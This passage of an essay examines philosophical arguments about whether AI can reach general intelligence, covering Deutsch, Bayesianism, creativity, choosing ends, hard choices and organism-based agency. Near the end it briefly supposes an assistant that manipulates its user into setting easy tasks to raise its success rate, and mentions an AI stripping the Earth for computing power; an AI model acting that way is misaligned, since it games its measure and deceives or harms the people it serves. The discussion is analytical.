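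Another of Deutsch's examples is less convincing. On thousands of days he saw a calendar on which the year began with 19, and he wasn't surprised when one day it began with 20. He takes this to show that he wasn't extrapolating from experience. But as a commenter points out in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, it shows only that he had more experience to draw on than those calendars. Anyone who has seen a 9 roll over to a 0 in other sequences of numbers will expect 2000 to follow 1999.

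In the interview, Deutsch also makes a stronger claim. He has no quarrel with Bayes' theorem, but he thinks theories don't have probabilities, and that evidence wouldn't support their predictions even if they did. He cites a proof that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. Take the theory H that it will be dry all weekend, and the evidence E that Saturday is dry. Suppose each day has a 50% chance of being dry, and a dry Saturday raises the chance of a dry Sunday to 80%. Seeing a dry Saturday then doubles the credence in H, from 0.4 to 0.8. Popper and Miller split H into a part that E logically implies and a part that it doesn't, which is "if Saturday is dry, the whole weekend will be". Credence in this second part falls, from 0.9 to 0.8. It can never rise, because the change is always

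−(1 − P(H | E)) × (1 − P(E))

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that evidence gives us no information about the future. The "if" statement started at 0.9 partly because it counts as true whenever Saturday is wet, and a dry Saturday rules out that case. The same observation raises credence in a dry Sunday from 0.5 to 0.8, which is the kind of learning from experience that Popper and Miller were supposed to have shown to be impossible.

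Deutsch's fourth premise is that goals are ideas like any others, and that a thinker creates and revises them along the way. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to a win. A person, however, can decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game.

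Deutsch put even more weight on this in a 2025 exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, but he also said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". By that standard, the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are not enough, because people had posed the conjectures.

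### Ideals with infinite computation

Richard Ngo, whose essay on coherent behaviour came up earlier, has separate objections to Bayesianism as an ideal. These objections don't rule out any kind of machine.

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Ngo describes a version of Blockhead, an imaginary AI that the philosopher Ned Block invented. It consists of a table listing the best action for every series of observations that takes less than a million years to make. For a million years it would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence, but it only looks up its actions, so studying it would teach us very little about thinking. Ngo thinks the same is true of an ideal Bayesian with Solomonoff's prior, which simulates every possible universe and checks which ones fit its observations. Its answers match those of good reasoning only in the limit of infinite computation, and it may reach them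 by an entirely different process.

Copying an ideal Bayesian can also make a person reason worse. An ideal Bayesian never goes back over old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion from that evidence. It considers every hypothesis, even that an evil demon is deceiving it, and gains nothing from making predictions in advance. Ngo accepts that people should start from base rates and change their minds when the evidence changes, but thinks this advice is sound without any proof about ideal reasoners.

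A commenter compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Thermodynamic equations don't improve a car engine by themselves, but an engineer who understands them may see where it wastes heat. Another commenter gives the example of a large company's spelling and grammar checker. After years of changes by different programmers, nobody remembered that its core was a prior multiplied by evidence. The commenter recognised the formula, noticed that two exponents differed for no good reason, and found that test data had leaked into the training data.

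These replies show that the theory can be a useful guide. But the comparison with Carnot is imperfect. An engineer can calculate how far a real engine falls short of Carnot's limit, but nobody can do this for a real mind and Solomonoff's limit, because Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable.

### Theories that are partly true

In his second essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo objects to assigning credences to whole theories. Credences apply to statements that are either true or false, and most good scientific theories aren't exactly true. Even general relativity can't be exactly right, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics. Physicists know that Newton's mechanics is false, so its credence should be about zero. But a character in *Solutions to problems with Bayesianism*, a dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the same of a theory about "fairies that make square circles".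 If both theories get a credence of about zero, their credences don't show that Newton's is the better theory.

Calling a statement "mostly true" doesn't always fix this, because its logical consequences may be much less true than it is. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Ngo would rather judge a model as a whole, by how closely it matches the structure of the world. He admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of this closeness.

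John Wentworth replied that degrees of truth are the wrong tool. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, it is more useful to ask how many metres off they might be, and a Bayesian can have credences about that. Similarly, an astronomer can be 99% sure that Newton's theory will predict Mars's position next month to within some small angle. Wentworth agreed that Bayesianism explains almost nothing about where good models come from, but he didn't think it gets in the way of finding them.

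Wentworth's reply seems to work for predictions, which may be all that an agent choosing between actions needs. It works less well for a physicist deciding which parts of Newton's theory to keep in the theory that replaces it.

Ngo also argues from how scientists make progress. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half the possibilities. Ngo observes that if everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one bit towards unifying quantum theory and gravity, they would have solved the problem many times over. Their bits might overlap, but physicists already have many observations that a unified theory must fit, and they mainly lack the theory itself. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism is a special case that applies when someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. He also thinks that Popper and Deutsch go too far in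 rejecting learning by induction altogether.

### The case against flying

*Theory Is All You Need*, by the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), applies a similar argument to language models. Its main example is powered flight. By 1903 inventors had been failing for centuries, and the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died after a crash. The scientist Joseph LeConte had compared bird species and found none over 50 pounds that could fly. Lord Kelvin had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in powered flight. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's attempt failed in public, and the *New York Times* estimated that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop.

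Felin and Holweg conclude that no rational Bayesian should have believed in powered flight. The Wrights believed in it anyway, and their belief led them to look for different data. They watched how birds hold their wings when they turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh. They also divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, built a wind tunnel to compare wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

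Felin and Holweg admit that they picked this example with hindsight and that it's hard to tell in advance which unsupported beliefs are delusions. People have believed just as stubbornly in perpetual motion machines.

The example also conflates believing that something will work with deciding to try it. Suppose the Wrights had only 2% credence in success, but valued it at 100 times the cost of trying. Trying then had an expected utility of 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for giving up. Felin and Holweg contrast the Bayesian view of belief with that of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who measured the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it. But Ramsey helped found the Bayesian view, and Savage also derived credences from choices between bets.

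Their better point is that Bayes' rule doesn't determine which observations are relevant. LeConte and the Wrights both studied birds, but neither could have used Bayes' rule to decide whether to record weights or wing positions. That decision depended on having some idea of how flight works.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. They think it would have classed Galileo as deluded, because nearly all those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. This is a reasonable worry about a system that only repeats the most common opinion in its training text, but it's a weaker objection to Bayesian reasoning, which doesn't count opinions. Galileo had seen through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system couldn't explain this, so a Bayesian would have counted it heavily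 against that system.

Their comparison with children is more useful. A child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in its first five years, while by their estimate a large language model in early 2024 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as much. Children clearly learn language differently and from far less text, but that doesn't show what a machine can do once it has learned.

In 2024 Felin and Holweg thought that language models merely repeated the wording of reasoning in their training data. They pointed to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, as a test of whether AI can solve new problems. AI scores on these puzzles have since risen sharply, including on a harder version called ARC-AGI-2. Felin and Holweg had allowed that future systems might reproduce abilities they considered uniquely human. They also thought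 that formulating a problem takes a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and the corpus doesn't test this because its puzzles are ready-made.

### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. *Exploring* finds something new, such as a chess opening, within an accepted style or set of rules. *Transforming* changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new kinds of geometry.

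Felin and Holweg grant language models the first kind of creativity but deny them most of the rest, because they think a model can't go beyond what its training text covers. The chess programs Deutsch discusses explore extremely well, but he denies that a program with a fixed goal can transform anything important. Ngo doesn't deny machines any of the three kinds. He thinks Bayesian theory leaves out the work of building models, whichever kind of creativity that takes.

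Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming depends on where one starts. General relativity was a transformation for astronomers brought up on Newton, but finding it would count as exploring if one started from Solomonoff's complete list of programs, which already includes it. A commenter in *Creative blocks*, another LessWrong discussion of the essay, uses this idea to call the conflict between Popper and Bayes a "paper tiger". Deutsch wants a machine that can reach any possible explanation, and Solomonoff's method already considers every computable one.

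That answer works for a machine with unlimited time. But if a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length, and no real machine can check them all. Another commenter says that "creativity is just search" is true but unhelpful, like saying dark matter is just physics. A real machine needs a way to find good candidates early.

### Proposing and judging

The process that proposes hypotheses needn't be Bayesian, and a separate process can judge them. The man with the dying houseplant might think of the mop bucket because he smells floor cleaner, or because a friend had the same problem, and then use Bayes' rule to compare that explanation with his others. The third premise is true, but a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule can also do other things.

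Popper's philosophy doesn't explain where guesses come from either. Criticism removes bad explanations but, like Bayes' rule, it needs existing hypotheses to work on. Deutsch tells Walker that conjecture is "a thing that we don't know how to model". So Popper and the Bayesians differ mostly on how to judge a hypothesis once somebody has one.

Deutsch thinks that Bayesians judge hypotheses badly. In 2011 physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the cause turned out to be a faulty connector. Deutsch says that Bayesian theory gives no criterion for whether to doubt relativity or the equipment, but it does give one to a physicist who has priors. Suppose she assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden fault that would produce this result, and 1 in a million to neutrinos really travelling faster than light. After the result, the fault is still 1,000 times as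 likely as faster-than-light neutrinos. Deutsch is right that this calculation doesn't locate the faulty connector. Someone had to check the equipment to find it.

A machine can also propose and judge explanations by itself. In "Creative blocks", Deutsch considers a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter. Its programmers can't specify the acceptable answers in advance, because then the explanations would be theirs and not new. A commenter replies that they don't have to, because the program could generate hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare them with the observations. This would fit Popper's description of discovery as "trial and the elimination of error".

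The hard part is eliminating bad explanations. Ptolemy's system could fit almost any planetary path with enough extra circles, so fitting the data isn't enough. Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would stop them from explaining the facts. Verne's continent qualifies, because frozen sea in its place would leave the icebergs unexplained. There is no agreed formula for how hard an explanation is to vary. Solomonoff's preference for short programs partly captures this quality, because every extra circle makes the program longer. Boden expected the same difficulty, writing in 1998 that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them.

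The remaining premise, the fourth, is the weakest. AI developers make language models by adjusting billions of numbers until a network does well at some task, not by building an exact Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses. The task doesn't determine what methods the network will learn. Deutsch's own account of human origins supports this point. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved because it was useful to copy other people's skills faithfully, and copying complex skills requires guessing what they are for. He rules out the usefulness of innovation as the cause because hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. So on Deutsch's view, selection for imitation produced minds that could create explanations. It's hard to see why training a machine to imitate human writing could never do the same.

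Deutsch could answer that imitation doesn't always lead to understanding. He thinks apes copy one another without knowing what the behaviour is for, and a language model might be doing a much more elaborate version of the same thing. That's possible, but it doesn't follow from anything Popper said about science, and showing it would require studying the models.

### Which premises a test could settle

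The first premise is a claim about how people gain knowledge, which historians and psychologists can check against cases. But if "conjecture" covers every way of getting an idea, almost any discovery will look like conjecture and criticism. The second premise is partly a point of logic, since a finite set of observations always fits more than one theory. The third follows from how updating works, so it needs no experiment.

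Researchers could test the fourth premise directly with a version of Felin and Holweg's thought experiment, by training a model only on texts from before some discovery, giving it the observations available at the time, and seeing whether it reaches the explanation. Success would count heavily against the premise, but failure would be weaker evidence for it, because the texts that survive from before 1900 may be too few to train a good model. Researchers would also find it hard to exclude every later edition, footnote or catalogue entry that reveals the answer.

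Altman's test is harder to score because it includes the machine's reasons for choosing the problem. A model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a convincing account of why quantum gravity fascinated it, even if fascination had nothing to do with the choice. Researchers could check the account by offering the model other problems and changing its instructions to see whether it still picked quantum gravity.

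## The argument that an agent must be able to choose and revise its ends

Deutsch's claim that human thinking is mostly about choosing motivations is part of an old philosophical argument. Expected utility theory takes a utility function as given and derives from it what an agent should do. But people also disown some of their desires, commit themselves to careers and learn to love things that once bored them. Several philosophers think that an agent that couldn't do these things would lack something important. They disagree about what it would lack, and a defender of the model would find some of their arguments much harder to answer than others.

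### The addict who doesn't care

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, and both may also want to stay clean. One wants to act on the desire to stay clean and is dismayed at acting on the craving instead. The other, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, has no preference about which desire to act on.

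A desire to have a certain desire is a *second-order desire*. Sider's lecture notes *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* distinguish this from a *second-order volition*, which is wanting a desire to be the one that produces action. For example, a therapist might want to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions are what make someone a person, and that animals and young children don't have them.

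Frankfurt allowed that a wanton, an agent that does not care which of its desires move it to act, could still reason well about how to get what it wants. This makes it look a lot like the agent in expected utility theory, which calculates how to satisfy its utility function but does not evaluate that function. Bostrom's agent does care what it will want in the future, but only because its future desires affect whether its current goals are achieved. If its goal is to count grains of sand, it will protect that goal without considering whether it would rather have a different one.

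One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more serious problem in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why a smoker's wish to be rid of a craving should count as the smoker's own view when the craving does not. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt held that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with a desire, but this seems to name what needs explaining without explaining it.

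Frankfurt was right that people care about which of their desires they act on. It doesn't follow that a machine must care about this to be capable, because a wanton, Frankfurt's term for an agent that doesn't, could plan, trade and build things as well as anyone else.

### Whether a rule about means needs a rule about ends

Most philosophers agree that a rational agent takes the means to its ends. Followers of David Hume often add that practical reason requires nothing more. Christine Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) argues that this position is incoherent.

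Suppose Mia says she wants to learn to swim but never goes to the pool. If her end is whatever she actually pursues, she hasn't failed to take the means to it, because she evidently preferred staying at home. On this view nobody can break the rule that we should take the means to our ends, so the rule can't guide anyone. To find fault with Mia, we have to say that swimming is still her end and gives her some reason to act, even if she never does. Korsgaard thinks this amounts to saying that she ought to pursue it, which is a requirement about ends.

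Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the Humeans. He agrees that a theory that infers people's ends from their behaviour is useless for giving advice, and compares it to the king in *The Little Prince* who commands the sun to set when it would set anyway. But a Humean can distinguish what people want from what they do. In Hubin's example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother, and keeps the peace because she thinks her mother will eventually ease off. Only standing up to her mother would work, so a Humean can tell Amelia that she is going about it the wrong way.

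A Humean can even advise Amelia to give up an end. If she can't have a healthy relationship, and wanting one uses up the effort she needs for everything else, she has a reason to stop wanting it. But a Humean won't say that an ultimate end is irrational in itself. Hume wrote that it wouldn't be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Korsgaard would ask why Amelia's ends give her any reason to act. Hubin answers that demanding a reason for ultimate ends assumes that Humeans are wrong. He seems right, and the argument more or less ends there, since Korsgaard thinks an end must be worth pursuing, while Humeans think it's enough that somebody cares about it. Korsgaard's own view also has a problem. Wallace (2001) explains in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* that she treats choosing an end as a commitment to its value. But people knowingly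 choose things they don't think are worth it, such as a fourth drink.

The exchange is a bigger problem for the "as if" reading of expected utility, because Hubin's defence works only if ends are something more than behaviour. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees, and couldn't see how this gave the man any reason to do so. Hubin agrees but says that being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it. People are disposed to fall asleep in meetings without valuing it. Humeans therefore need to explain what turns a disposition into a value, and the answer would matter a great deal for a machine that might have only dispositions.

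### Plans and the parts of a plan

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions play a role that beliefs and desires can't. Suppose someone would be equally happy to spend a week in Wales or Scotland, and on Monday decides on Wales. They don't like Wales any better than they did on Sunday, but they now look up trains to Cardiff, turn down a dinner in Edinburgh that week and don't reconsider the choice every morning.

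Bratman also described a person playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting the target in either game wins a prize, but the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Each shot is difficult, so it makes sense to try for both. The player can reasonably want to hit each target while knowing that only one hit is possible. But it would be irrational to intend to hit both, because a person's intentions, unlike their desires, have to be jointly achievable.

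A defender of expected utility can accept all this and treat plans as a way to save effort, since an agent with unlimited computation could work out the best action afresh at every moment. Bratman explained plans largely by people's limited time to deliberate and their need to coordinate. This fits well with bounded optimality, where the best program for a limited machine might be one that sticks to its plans. AI researchers have built agents with explicit intentions since the 1980s. So Bratman gives a good reason to add plans to the model of a bounded agent, but an agent could have plans without ever revising its ultimate ends.

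In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan doubts that taking means to ends is a distinct kind of rationality. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, and buying the blocks beforehand is a precondition, so neither is a means in the ordinary sense. A person who knocks before entering a friend's room is respecting the friend's privacy, and needn't be trying to bring about an outcome in which privacy has been respected. Sylvan thinks such actions are rational because of the larger activity or value they serve. When an action is only a means, as with factory work done purely for the pay, Sylvan thinks that the worker is alienated from it and that rationality shouldn't require alienation.

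The point about the toy house is good, but someone who scrubs an oven only to get a deposit back seems perfectly rational, even if the scrubbing means little to them. Expected utility theory also doesn't need a sharp line between means and ends, since the outcomes in Savage's table can include having built the house oneself.

### Values the agent can't yet grasp

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it's wonderful, but no human can know what it is like, and anyone who accepts will care about different things afterwards. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. The chooser can't assign a utility to the outcome, and may have a different utility function afterwards. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what that life would be like.

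The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can treat this as uncertainty about their own utilities, and give some weight to the person they would become. Suppose Sam gives a utility of 60 to staying childless and 40 to having a child, but as a parent would give 90 to having one. If Sam's present self gets weight w and the future parent gets the rest, having a child is worth

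40w + 90(1 − w)

This is more than 60 when w is below 0.6. So the model can represent Sam's choice, but it doesn't determine w. The calculation also puts both selves' utilities on a common scale, although each scale is partly conventional.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about slower changes that people work at. In one example, a student takes a music appreciation class although symphonies still bore her. She thinks they contain something she can't hear yet, and she wants to learn to hear it. If she already valued the music fully, she wouldn't need the class, and if she didn't value it at all, she would have no reason to take it. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic* because it stands in for a better one that she'll have later.

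One reply is that the student already has an ordinary desire, perhaps to enjoy what her friends enjoy. That would be true of some students, but a student with only that desire would be just as happy with a pill that made her enjoy any noise her friends were listening to, and an aspirant would refuse it. A defender of utility theory could instead give the student a utility for "whatever experienced listeners hear in this", much as Karni and Vierø's explorer assigns a utility to consequences nobody can yet imagine. This would explain why she goes to the first class, but not how she comes to tell a good performance from a bad one.

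### Options on a par

Ruth Chang, who suggested the money pump with the egg and the album, thinks such choices show a gap in how people usually compare values. Someone might find neither a career in law nor one in graphic design better than the other, even if the lawyer's pay rose by £500 a year. The two careers aren't equal either, by Thornley's extra-coin test, which philosophers call the *small-improvement test*.

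Many decision theorists conclude only that the person has incomplete preferences. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the careers are *on a par*: comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but very different in kind. She thinks a coin flip is fine when two options can't be compared at all, but that when they are on a par, nothing about the options themselves makes a coin flip acceptable.

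Some philosophers think one career is better and the chooser doesn't know which. Similarly, adding a coin to one of two sealed jars of unknown contents won't help anyone choose between them. In earlier work, Chang replied that a person can taste a coffee and a jasmine tea, find neither tastier, and find that a slightly better coffee doesn't change this. It's hard to see what fact about their own enjoyment they could be missing.

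Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell that people should settle hard choices by commitment (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). On her view, a person can make law the better career for them by committing to it. A Humean would say that the person has simply acquired a new preference. On either view, the person's earlier values didn't determine the result.

Her proposal for AI follows from this. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project to build systems that flag hard choices and pass them to people. A recruitment system would rank applicants by stated criteria, but when two very different applicants were on a par, it would prompt the hiring committee to decide which values mattered more for the job. The committee's decision would also change how the system ranked later applicants. The project was due to last a year and used simplified models.

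Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, asks how a machine could recognise a hard choice. A system that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie, so it never identifies a hard choice. A system that calls a choice hard whenever each option is better in some respect identifies far too many. It would count the choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake as hard, because the cake is better in one respect. Wang suggests giving the machine several reasonable sets of weights and having it call a choice hard when they favour different options.

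| Applicant | Productivity | Teamwork | Score with 40% weight on productivity | Score with 60% weight on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Anna, slightly more productive | 9.5 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Ben ranks higher under one set of weights and Anna under the other. Making Anna slightly more productive doesn't change that, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. Wang hasn't built such a system, and notes that it would probably be slower and more expensive than an ordinary one.

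Wang disagrees with Chang about what should happen next, since a self-driving car can't stop in traffic to consult its owner. Flipping a coin seems fine for some hard choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but not for deciding whether to join a war or stay with one's ailing mother. People can resolve serious choices like this by changing their priorities. Wang thinks no current AI agent can do this as people do, because even systems that modify their own objectives follow rules that humans designed for human purposes.

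That last step doesn't follow, because people didn't design the learning mechanisms in their own brains either. Wang replies that nobody made humans to serve a higher being's purposes, but where the ability came from doesn't limit what a machine could do with it. Wang also doubts that machines should have the ability, since people might not accept the machines' new priorities.

### The reasons behind a preference

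In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a *thin* concept because it tells us that one option ranks above another but not why. Suppose two people prefer the same film, one because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter. Their preferences match here but diverge when they are offered a three-hour comedy. We need to know their reasons to predict what they will choose, or to choose well for them.

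Those reasons usually involve *thick* concepts, such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship first evaluates each country for freedom and for security, then tries to weigh these against each other, and then decides. The weighing sometimes fails, which leaves a gap in the person's preferences. Because this process produces the preferences, they can change when the person's reasons change.

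A defender of utility theory can put the reasons into the utility function, adding points for jokes and subtracting points for length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a first attempt. They object that applying concepts such as novelty takes complex reasoning, but a utility function can be complex too. Their better objection is that people may not always be able to weigh their values against each other, as a single total requires.

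They also apply this to how companies train AI models. Raters who compare two answers mostly judge which is the better answer of its kind, which is different from judging what users want from life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that such training optimises for a snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Wang points out that these standards can conflict too. For example, a good assistant should be honest and kind, but sometimes can't fully be both.

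### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer makes the more radical claim that rational people don't have goals and rational AI shouldn't either. Grietzer thinks people guide their actions by *practices*, an idea that comes partly from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics, is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions. In a healthy practice, actions that meet the standards well tend to produce more such actions later.

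The mathematician Terence Tao listed many qualities that can make mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and usefulness, and noticed that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others. He also thought that the best results belong to a larger story. His case study was Endre Szemerédi's theorem about evenly spaced numbers, whose different proofs connected distant parts of mathematics. Tao wrote that mathematicians have a sense that some work is "on to something", although they can't define it.

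Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to split mathematical practice into a goal (as many good theorems as possible) and a theory about how to reach it, because part of what makes a proof excellent is that it builds on earlier excellent work and makes more possible. Mathematicians therefore advance mathematics by doing it well, and learn more about what "well" means as they go. Grietzer sums this up as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". The phrase also fits kindness, since someone who cares about kindness wants more of it in the world but won't bully people into it.

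Promoting science scientifically matters most when people are wrong. A scientist who only wanted everyone to believe the truth might fake data for a theory they were sure of. Publishing the real data instead lets others find out if the theory is false, so the practice corrects mistakes that no individual would have caught alone.

Grietzer also gives a rule for making decisions. The agent scores each action on how well it exemplifies *x* and adds a score for how much *x* it expects from its own future actions. Both scores have upper limits, and the limit on the future score is lower. If *x* is honesty, for example, an action might get up to 10 points for its own honesty and up to 3 for the honesty the agent expects from its future actions.

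| Action | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer bluntly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Answer a little less frankly, in a way that makes candour easier later | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Tell a huge lie that secures a lifetime of honesty | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent accepts a little less honesty now in exchange for much more later, but it refuses to tell the huge lie that an agent maximising its total lifetime honesty would tell.

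The rule works well only if excellent actions are usually also good for the future of the practice. Grietzer concedes that this can fail. If a billionaire offered mathematics $100 billion in return for a famous mathematician doing some long division, the long division would do more for mathematics than any theorem. It's also hard to say where a practice ends. An AI mathematician that opens a programming tool is plausibly doing mathematics, and one that strips the Earth for computing power plausibly isn't. Grietzer responds by adding *support practices*, such as couples therapy for a marriage, and general virtues, such as kindness, that apply to everything an agent does.

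Bad practices can sustain themselves too. In a family feud, each well-executed act of revenge provokes the next, and the children learn the standards for judging revenge. So a practice can have the structure Grietzer describes without being worth joining. "People don't have goals" is also an overstatement, since a mathematician trying to prove a theorem has one. It's more plausible that she has no final goal from which all her smaller ones follow.

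### What a richer utility function explains

Defenders of expected utility can answer all these arguments by enlarging the utility function. If people care which desires move them, or how they bring things about, those can count as part of the outcome. Any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories, and Grietzer accepts that one fits people who follow practices. Hubin asks in what sense utilities that merely summarise behaviour can explain it. A fair test is whether anyone could write the function down beforehand and use it to predict something new.

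Frankfurt's unwilling addict passes this test. If a smoker's utility function subtracts points for being ruled by a craving, it predicts that the smoker would pay for a pill to remove the craving even if cigarettes became free and harmless. A wanton, who doesn't care which desires move him, would not. The preference about preferences explains this difference, but it doesn't answer Watson's question about which desire counts as the smoker's own.

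Grietzer's rule passes too, because it is already a utility function and predicts that the agent will refuse the huge lie. So expected utility theory can describe such an agent, as a defender would say. But anyone who assumed that the agent wanted as much honesty as possible would have predicted that it would tell the lie. Grietzer found the right function by thinking about what it is to care about honesty, not by deriving it from the theory.

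The hiring committee is a harder case. Once it has decided that productivity matters more than teamwork, one can write a utility function that favours productivity from that date. If it had chosen teamwork, another function would have fitted equally well. The function only records the decision unless an observer could have predicted it from the committee's earlier values.

Enlarging the utility function can also change the agent it is supposed to describe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that carries out whatever task its user sets, with no preference about which task that is. Suppose its designers give it a single utility function that adds up its successes over time. If it succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, it has a reason to persuade its user to set easy ones. The designers could avoid this by making an assistant that doesn't rank one series of tasks against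 another, but then no single utility function would represent its preferences.

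## The argument that only living things can be agents

The assistant in the last example gets all its tasks from its user. Some biologists and philosophers think every machine that runs on algorithms similarly depends on others for its goals, because only living things can have goals of their own. They conclude that such a machine isn't really an agent and that it will never have general intelligence. These two conclusions need different evidence, and the one about intelligence is much harder to defend.

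### Uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, point out that a screwdriver can do much more than tighten screws. It can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They call such opportunities *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, good or bad. Their argument goes roughly like this:

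1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. There may not be infinitely many, but they depend on who has the object, what they want and what else is to hand.
2. One use doesn't imply another. An engine block can hold down papers, and its corners can crack coconuts, but nobody could deduce the second use from the first.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within an *ontology*, the objects, properties and rules that its program defines. It can combine these but can't add to them.
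4. So an algorithm can't find a new use unless its ontology already contains that use in some form.
5. General intelligence requires finding new uses, so no system that only runs algorithms can have it.

They compare a program's world to Lego. Bricks that fit together by fixed rules allow a vast number of constructions, but a builder with sticky tape and a cutter can make things those rules don't cover.

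The argument also applies to robots, in their view. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that these properties matter and the block's position doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and none of them looks like progress, the robot can find it only by luck.

### Unlisted but not out of reach

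After the Lego example, Roli and colleagues infer that possibilities nobody can list beforehand cannot be treated purely algorithmically. This inference is the weak point, because a program can search without a list of what it will find. A metal detector finds coins and old nails in a field without a list of what is buried there, because it only needs a test for metal. Similarly, a robot could knock the coconut against everything it comes across and check whether the shell has cracked.

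Turing's result about programs that never stop provides a more exact counterexample. No algorithm can list all and only these programs, but an algorithm can easily recognise many of them, such as a program whose only instruction is to go back to the start. So even if no algorithm could list every use of a screwdriver, which people can't do either, an algorithm might still find a great many.

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick from the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break breakable things. They don't count this as discovering a new use, because the ontology already contained it. Suppose a robot has a physics simulator that includes the shape, weight and hardness of everything in the room, and its designers never thought about coconuts. The robot tries out movements in the simulator and finds that the corner works.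 If that discovery was already in the simulator, then an animal's discoveries are already in the laws of physics and the animal's brain. Roli and colleagues cite Caledonian crows as improvisers, but by this standard the crows wouldn't be discovering new uses either.

The coconut robot faces a real difficulty, because a search with no signs of progress can take impossibly long. But crows face it too, and learning can help both. Roli and colleagues reply that a learning system's ontology is still implicit in its training data and set-up, and that its designers decide what counts as success. The point about ontology is weak, because a neural network trained on photographs or text forms categories that its designers neither named nor chose. The data limit which categories it can form, much as senses and experience limit an animal's. The point about who decides what counts as success is a separate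 objection, and the rest of the case depends on it.

### Deciding what matters

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) start from what they call the *problem of relevance*, which is that an agent has to decide what to take into account before it can solve a problem. For example, someone who smells smoke in the kitchen checks the toaster and ignores the colour of the tiles, the day of the week and countless other things.

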